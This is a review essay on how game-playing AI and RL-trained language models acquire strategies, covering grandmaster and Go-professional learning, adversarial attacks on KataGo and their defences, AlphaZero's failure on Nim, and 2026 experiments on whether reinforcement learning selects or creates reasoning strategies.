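The changes in the table are calculated from the counts. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which does not match their own figures. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The first player accounted for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers, and the fourth for one.

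If study had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve in about one in 16 experiments. The results for individual concepts provide somewhat more evidence. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much the average would vary by chance) of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the reported counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain still looks more like a result of learning than of chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were right.

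Even a real gain would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts. They may have become used to the format, or started looking for strange moves because AlphaZero's solutions were often strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for moves that are not obvious. That is reasonable, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that even a player at this level was looking for the wrong kind of move.

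The researchers could have tested this explanation with a control group of other grandmasters, who would have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles. They made such a comparison for the student network but not for people. Each grandmaster also received different concepts, so nobody can check whether two people learned the same one.

The test puzzles were new, so players could not have solved them by simply memorising positions. The results are weaker evidence that players understood the concept, because it applied in every puzzle. A player who understands the bishop's detour should also recognise positions where provoking the pawn wastes time, but the test included none. Someone who had learned only to distrust the natural move could have scored well. Matching AlphaZero's choice is also a strict standard, since another move may be about as good.

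The players' comments suggest they gained something. One called an idea "something new", and another comment described a pawn advance near White's own king as "not natural". After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, one grandmaster explained in detail how a quiet queen move prepared that advance. Following an explanation is part of understanding an idea, but it is easier than finding the idea in a game. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

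### How professional Go players improved

Studies of professional Go have far more data, because players have kept records of their games for centuries. Researchers usually measure the quality of a move with a strong program, which estimates the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program prefers. The difference between the two estimates is how much the player's choice lowered the chance of winning.

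*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews several such studies. In one, Choi and colleagues found that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the same kind of learning as AlphaGo appeared. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

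The timing suggests that the program caused the improvement, but other things may have contributed, such as the wide publicity Go received after Lee Sedol's defeat. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that players in the South Korean army had no access to the program while other professionals did, which helps separate these explanations. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the army players did not improve significantly and the others did.

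This comparison is better evidence of a cause than a trend alone, since both groups lived through the same events. But nobody assigned the players to the groups at random, so Army players may have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents. If their group was small, it could also have improved a little without the change being statistically significant.

In a later paper (2023), Shin and colleagues studied whether players had also become more original. They counted a move as novel if it differed from what people had played before. Beheim (2025) summarises the result in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* as a remarkable increase in new opening play between 2018 and 2021, together with better moves. Bilalić and colleagues add that novelty was associated with higher-quality moves after the new programs arrived, and take this to mean that players were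 devising their own strategies.

Copying could produce the same pattern. A professional might memorise a program's reply to a common opening and play it in a tournament. The move would count as novel because it is new to the record of human games, and it would score well because quality is measured with a similar program, even if the player had no idea why it works.

Shin and colleagues argue that the programs improved players' reasoning and encouraged them to experiment, as well as giving them moves to copy. Researchers can separate these explanations by looking at moves that nobody could have memorised. Opening positions recur from game to game, but by the middle of a game the players have nearly always reached a position that is new to both of them. Copying alone should therefore improve mainly the opening, while better judgement should also improve later moves, including those where the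 player disagrees with the program. The army comparison cannot distinguish between the two, because players with access to a program could use it either to memorise moves or to study the reasons for them.

Measures of agreement between people and programs have a similar limit. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human players' moves matched the program's more and more often over the centuries, and agreement rose steeply from 2017. The paper suggests that the steep rise may be due to people copying programs. Copying cannot explain the earlier increase, when people were moving towards the same choices without any such program to copy.

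### Whether openings became more alike

If everyone learns from the same few programs, they might all end up using the same openings. Beheim tested this with 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. He classified each game by its first two moves, treating positions that differ only by rotation or reflection as the same.

Counting the different openings would be misleading, because most of the 256 that appear in the records are very rare, and the eight most common account for 90% of the games. Beheim therefore used a measure that gives common openings more weight,

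D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games with opening i. If players use eight openings equally often, D is 8. If they use two, but one of them appears in 90% of games, D is only about 1.4. For the whole collection, D is about 11.

Variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when the new programs arrived. On this measure, AlphaGo and its successors did not start the trend towards similar openings. Beheim points instead to the shift in professional Go from many small communities to a few very large ones by the internet era, where a popular opening can quickly displace the others. This is also a correlation, but it at least fits the order of events.

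Within one major family of openings, players did narrow their choices after 2016, abandoning some of the many continuations they had developed in the internet era. An overall measure can hide changes like this, so whether researchers find narrowing depends partly on which moves they count.

Beheim also compared each year's mix of openings with the previous year's. The difference rose sharply in 2018 and soon returned to its earlier level. He describes the influence of AI on openings as modest and short-lived. But a comparison of consecutive years measures how fast play is changing, so even a lasting change can produce only a brief peak. Suppose an opening appears in 80% of games up to 2017 and in 20% from 2018 onwards. The measure jumps in 2018 and falls back to zero in 2019, although the change in play is permanent.

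Looking only at the first two moves also misses much of what players could learn from the programs. An early invasion at the 3-3 point, one of AlphaGo's best-known contributions, requires an opposing stone in the corner. White could play it on the second move of the game, but players nearly always wait longer. Beheim partly allowed for this by comparing the first 50 moves of thousands of games, and found small extensions of existing openings after 2016 but no new families. His comparison measured how many moves would have to change to turn one game into another, so it gave no extra weight to important moves. The rise in new sequences that Shin and colleagues found is therefore compatible with Beheim's finding that the families of openings stayed stable.

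The Go records also contain sudden changes that had nothing to do with computers. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had become increasingly popular and had a respectable record of wins. Professionals soon stopped playing it. Someone who had only the game records might attribute a similar drop after 2016 to a program.

Beheim sees the programs as a natural experiment on whether human openings were an accident of history. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet it arrived at openings that people already favoured, which suggests that those openings were not an accident. The long rise in agreement before 2017 supports this argument, as does AlphaZero's discovery of popular human openings in chess. Games from after 2016 cannot support it, because people were by then learning from programs.

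Agreement with the program about the opening is weak evidence of how well a person plays the rest of the game. Beheim notes that no human player has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's was 5,185. With a gap that large, a person would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand, even after choosing the same first moves as the program.

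## Controlled tests of where superhuman play breaks down

Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo once, in the fourth game of their 2016 match. The turning point was his move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that day that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 (us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces the posts). He said the value network's output was "around 70%" then and dived only at move 87, so the program's estimate did not reflect the damage for about eight moves.

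Google puts the chance of move 78 being played at one in 10,000, the same figure as for AlphaGo's own move 37. This low prior probability might explain why the search had not prepared for the stone. It explains the next eight moves less well, because the stone was already on the board. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said the team would work out in London why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes. A single game cannot show how common such misjudgements are. To find out, researchers have to put a program in similar trouble many times under controlled conditions.

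### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but its developers could run KataGo's network on any position. They used that network during the adversary's tree search to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

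The adversary began with a random network, which would lose every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weaker version and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. People would agree that those stones were dead, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo was trained to use, they cost KataGo the territory. This looks more like a technicality of the rules than a weakness at Go, and the researchers fixed it by forbidding KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the modified KataGo.

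Researchers trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, and this one found a real weakness. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

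The trick also worked without the patch, as the table shows.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, more search clearly helped, though it didn't solve the problem. Averaging over more simulations does little to correct a network that overrates a whole type of position.

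The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is a bad Go player that amateurs beat easily. A rating scale cannot represent these results because it puts all players in one order.

The adversary had access to KataGo's network, but a human can use its method without that access. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people were running. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without ever having trained against it.

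Professionals and enthusiasts had spent thousands of hours practising and analysing with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. People rarely build large rings in normal games, and they had little reason to suspect that a beginner's trap would work on a program so much stronger than they were.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

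*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new adversaries against each finished program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
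| Ring positions in self-play, to May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Long ring, many stones exposed to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Long ring, many stones exposed to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

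In the first row's attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that the recapture would do this. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as part of its input. Giving up the stones would have been pointless even if the rule had not applied.

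In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. It still lost to new adversaries, including one that won 81% of games at 512 simulations and took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo.

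That attack almost stopped working at 4,096 simulations, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more training of this kind could plausibly make finding an attack take too much computation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to generate varied attacks might help the defence. The tests also favour the attacker in one respect, because the defended program never changes while the adversary trains, and a program that kept learning from its losses would be harder to beat.

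The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety piece by piece, which could fail on a big ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations. It won two of three games against professionals but was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

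This rules out convolution as the sole cause. The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because the two sides share their blind spots. That explains the original weakness well, but it explains less about why the defended versions, which had encountered many rings, still failed on slightly different ones. People find the variants about equally easy to handle. The networks seem to have learned each kind of ring more or less separately, without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

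### Nim and its exact solution

In Go, researchers can identify a blunder in hindsight, but nobody knows the best move in most positions. Nim has a complete solution, so researchers can check every choice a program makes. The game starts with several rows of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single row, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the best move, write the size of each row in binary and count the 1s in each column. With rows of 3, 4 and 5, this gives

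| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move loses, against correct play, if every column has an even number of 1s. Here the twos column is odd, so the player can win by making it even. The only move that does this is taking two counters from the row of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any reply changes a single row, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. An empty board has only even columns, so only the first player can reach it by taking the last counter.

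In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven rows. The first five rows began with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth with 11 and the seventh with 13. The program's playing strength, measured against its own earlier versions, rose quickly with five rows and more slowly with six. With seven, it stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training, and the policy's first choice was hardly better than a random move.

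With five rows, the program's policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning opening move, taking the whole row of 9. But with rows of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last row, which loses. The two 5s cancel out, and 1 and 3 together match a row of 2, so the winning move is to take seven, leaving 2. The search gave that move only about nine of more than four million simulations. In a six-row position, the policy also preferred losing moves, but less confidently, and the search found the winning move after about 65,000 simulations.

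The seven-row program failed from the first move. Its policy gave all the moves nearly equal probabilities, and its value estimates were all close to even. The paper lists three winning openings, but one, taking seven from the row of 9, is a misprint or a mistake, since the correct number to take from that row is three, according to the binary sum. The other two each received less than 2% of the four million simulations.

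Zhou and Riis also report how often the value network correctly told won positions from lost ones. Most Nim positions are wins for the player to move, so always guessing a win is a better baseline than the coin toss they use. The last column gives the score for that guess across all possible positions, calculated from the rules.

| Rows | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
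|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The 90% for five rows therefore does not by itself show skill, although the network did distinguish sharply between good and bad moves in the opening. With six and seven rows, the network did much worse than a program that ignored the board.

### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

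When Nim row sizes are written in binary, a column's parity is whether it has an even or odd number of 1s, and removing a single counter can reverse it. Suppose one row is hidden and could hold from 0 to 7 counters, and no visible row has more than 7. Whatever the visible rows are, exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the hidden row makes the position a loss for the player to move, so the visible rows provide no information about who is winning. In Go or chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is winning.

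Neural networks learn by small improvements, and parity allows almost none. A network that accounts for most of the counters predicts the winner no better than one that ignores them all, so training has nothing to reinforce until the rule is nearly complete. Self-play also produces wrong labels, because the side in the losing position often wins early games between weak players. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings. The AlphaZero loop then stalls, because the policy and value estimates do not help the search, and the search does not find better moves for the network to learn.

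Two control experiments support this account. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each five-row position, so it did not have to generalise. The table's policy chose the right move about twice as often as the network's. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain rows. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. The second control is weaker evidence than it appears, because "take one" is simpler than nearly any other rule, whether or not that rule involves parity.

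Zhou and Riis do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. They used one small network that reads the counters in sequence, although the order of the rows makes no difference in Nim. The input had a 1 for every counter, so the network also had to learn binary numbers. The program ran 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, compared with AlphaZero's 800. A different network, a more helpful input or more simulations might do better with seven rows, and Zhou and Riis did not test newer variants of AlphaZero. Their experiments are good evidence that this design fails on a game a child can learn to solve, but weaker evidence that the whole approach must fail.

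### Winning games and judging positions

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it has often seen. Self-play mostly trains and tests champions, and match results are weak evidence of how well a system plays in positions that neither side tends to reach.

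The gap can appear in real games. In a game between the chess programs Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, White could force checkmate in five moves. The first of these moves was the second choice of Leela's policy, with a probability of 16.5%, but Leela's search had not found the mate after examining over a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional chess program would typically find it almost instantly. A low prior on the first move therefore cannot fully explain this failure, though it might explain the one at Lee's move 78.

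This matters for studies that use a strong program to evaluate play. KataGo evaluated the shoulder hit at move 37 in an ordinary position, of a kind in which it has beaten strong opponents many times. But its evaluation of a large ring of stones could be wrong by almost the full value of the game, and a user could not detect the error from the program's rating or stated confidence.

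## Experiments on language models: are the strategies new or already there?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins. If it then gets better at mathematics, it may have found new methods, or it may just use its existing methods more often. Researchers have debated this since 2025, and several controlled experiments in 2026 tested it.

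### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem, writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it on test cases. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

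In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times. Each answer then gets the score

(r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

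Language models usually train without the tree search that AlphaGo Zero used, although AlphaProof is an exception. Without search, a model has to come across a new strategy by chance while writing an answer. The whole answer, often thousands of tokens long, then gets a single reward, regardless of which steps made it right or wrong.

Suppose a base model uses a certain strategy once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9999ᵏ, which is 0.64% for 64 attempts and 9.7% for 1,024. It takes about 6,900 attempts to reach an even chance. A researcher who samples 64 answers would almost certainly conclude that the model lacks the strategy. But if the strategy turns up during training and earns a reward, it becomes a little more likely, and it may eventually become routine. It would then look to users like a new ability, although the base model already used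 it on rare occasions.

### Selection or creation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, coding and image-based problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

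Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They argue that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but loses some of the rarer ones. In one of their training runs, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. They also tested a model given supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning. It scored higher than its base model at every value of k, which suggests that pass@k can detect when a model gains a wider range of abilities.

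In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued, by contrast, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Yue and colleagues had explicitly left open whether much more training would change their result, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

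In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data limits what a system can learn, and that systems will surpass people mainly by acting in an environment and learning from the results. ProRL's finding is what we would expect if they are right, although answering a fixed collection of problems is a narrow kind of experience. Yue and colleagues also suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce new strategies, as it did in Go.

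### The "aha moment"

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write longer chains of thought during reinforcement learning, in which it checked its work and reconsidered its approach. DeepSeek had not first trained it on worked examples of such reasoning. People called this the "aha moment", and many took it as a sign that the model had discovered reflection for itself.

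Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found similar behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning, as *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) recounts. This is not very surprising, because human text contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have made this existing behaviour more frequent and more effective.

Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, searched models' answers for keywords that signal strategies such as self-reflection and breaking a problem into parts. Models with 0.5 billion parameters used none of these strategies and gained little from reinforcement learning. In one run, the reward rose to about 0.3 and then collapsed to zero, though this may have been a technical failure. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters already used some strategies, and after training they used more of them and answered more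 accurately. These results fit the selection view, but larger models are better at most things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having the strategies beforehand.

### Choosing between forward and backward reasoning

In June 2026, Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported an experiment in which they controlled which strategies a model learned before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

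Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3 modulo 11, a model can reason backwards by computing 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. It can also reason forwards by building up the equation x + 4 = 3 and solving it. Backward reasoning is easier for problems like this one, and forward reasoning is easier when the starting number is given.

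The researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked examples with two to five operations. The examples used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine operations.

| Reasoning in the examples | Problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
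|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Find the result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Find the starting number | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Find the result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Find the starting number | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Find the starting number | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that had learned both strategies soon began using the better one for each problem. The models that had learned only one never found the other, although it would have earned them far more reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear, so they conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing strategies and improves them.

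They call selection the largest cause of the improvement, but their figures suggest that practice mattered about as much. The mixed model went from solving 47% of the problems to solving 96%. If it had only learned to choose strategies perfectly, and had used each one as skillfully as the single-strategy models did before reinforcement learning, it would have solved about 70%. This estimate is rough, because the mixed model's skill in each strategy may have differed from theirs.

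Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to combine skills. Each problem joined several small calculations, with each one after the first using the previous answer. When the worked examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. They note that this result conflicts with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

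### Building shortcuts from known steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues reached a different conclusion in July 2026. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Each rule allows one letter to replace a short string, or the reverse. For example, *ae* can become *c*, and *bc* can become *a*. They first trained the network on long random chains of these replacements.

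In the next stage, the network received a long string and had to reduce it to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that used only the original rules would not fit within that limit. The network could succeed with a shortcut, such as turning *bae* directly into *a* instead of first writing *bc*. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, so the network could also have earned it with invalid steps.

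The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After 32,768 failures, its average success rate on these problems was very probably below one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that the model had learned many valid shortcuts, which it reused across problems. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the original rules at around 12,500.

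Gradual learning can explain how training reached solutions the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a hard problem needs two shortcuts, and the base model uses each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It would use both about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each shortcut separately until the model uses it half the time, the chance of using both rises to one in four. AlphaZero's training could build up strategies of several unusual moves in much the same way.

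Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this training with a simpler method that keeps the successful answers and trains the model to imitate them. The simpler method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. They traced the difference to how the methods treat failures. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Imitation reinforces the shortcut along with everything else in the successful answer. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

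However, the shortcuts appeared reliably only when the network's original training contained many runs of consecutive reductions. When the researchers kept the total number of reductions about the same but scattered them more, few shortcuts emerged.

In a second experiment, they used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. They hid the names of the operations and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty.

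The researchers also counted how often the trained model applied each shortcut correctly. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.

| Shortcut | Needed during training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

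The third shortcut shows that the model had learned more than a fixed list of rewarded steps. The model never used the fourth, which works on a different principle.

These experiments are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce strategies the base model practically never uses. But the hard problems were hard only because of the length limit. With more space, the base model might have solved them one step at a time, as Qwen3-4B did with 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit. Training produced much shorter ways to solve these problems, which is a weaker result than solving problems the base model could not solve at any length.

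### A few decisive words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) looked for the specific words that make a trained model better. It compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice for the next token whenever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain.

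One of these choices was the opening word. The trained model normally began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from later choices. About three-quarters of the changes in a sample of successful answers were ordinary differences in wording, so it is hard to tell from reading them which ones mattered.

The experiment also helps interpret the aha moment. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Adding the word does not by itself improve the model's reasoning, though pausing to reconsider may help at the right point.

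Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement by "sharpening" the base model, which makes its likely answers more likely without any training. Sharpening did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems, so the original improvement seems to involve more than a general preference for likely answers. However, sharpening also left more answers unfinished, and a better version of the method might have done more.

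The paper's title describes the borrowed tokens as decisions the base model "would not make". That is too strong, because the base model only ranked other tokens higher and might still pick the borrowed ones some of the time.

Even so, the result exposes a weakness in one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They reported that a trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens fairly high probabilities on average. They took this as evidence that the base model was likely to produce such answers itself. But an answer can have low perplexity and still contain a few unlikely tokens. If a base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises only to 1.14, but the chance of choosing all ten is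 one in 10 billion. The chance of finding the solution could be much higher, because other wordings might lead to it, but perplexity cannot measure that chance.

### Where the experiments agree

In all three 2026 studies, the result depended heavily on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models needed to have seen a strategy already, Abdulsalam and colleagues' network needed practice with chains of reductions, and the base model produced 96% of the tokens in Zhang and colleagues' mixed answers. None of the studies supports the idea that reinforcement learning can create a method from nothing, but all three show that it can make a large practical difference even when it builds on existing skills.

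The June and July studies reach different conclusions about whether anything new appears, possibly because of the length of training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the artificial language began to spread at around 5,000. The models and tasks were too different to compare the numbers directly, but the gap fits ProRL's claim that new behaviour needs prolonged training.

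### Limits of pass@k

Zhang and colleagues also measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts per problem.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappeared only at 256 attempts, so a study that stopped at 128 might have concluded that training had expanded what the model could solve. *INFUSER* (2026) reports a trained model that stayed ahead of its base model on four sets of mathematics problems, but only up to 128 attempts. On a set of general reasoning problems, the base model caught up at four attempts.

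The same caution applies to *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), in which Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a model only on logic puzzles. Its pass@32 on 100 hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions added seven percentage points, ordinary reinforcement learning added six, and an extra reward for unusual correct solutions added seven. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model propose and test ideas about 70% less often on the mathematics problems, and the extra reward largely restored this behaviour. The model did improve, but 32 attempts are too few to establish that the base model could not have solved the same problems.

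Lucky guesses matter more as k grows. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single correct answer earns full credit and that mathematics benchmarks usually don't grade the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models don't guess this blindly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be lucky. Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

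Researchers usually estimate pass@k from n samples, c of them correct, as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples from the base and trained models. If one of the 512 answers to a problem is correct, the formula gives a pass@256 of 50% for that problem. One lucky guess on an otherwise unsolved problem therefore adds 0.4 percentage points to the average over 120 problems, more than the 0.2-point difference between the two models at k = 256.

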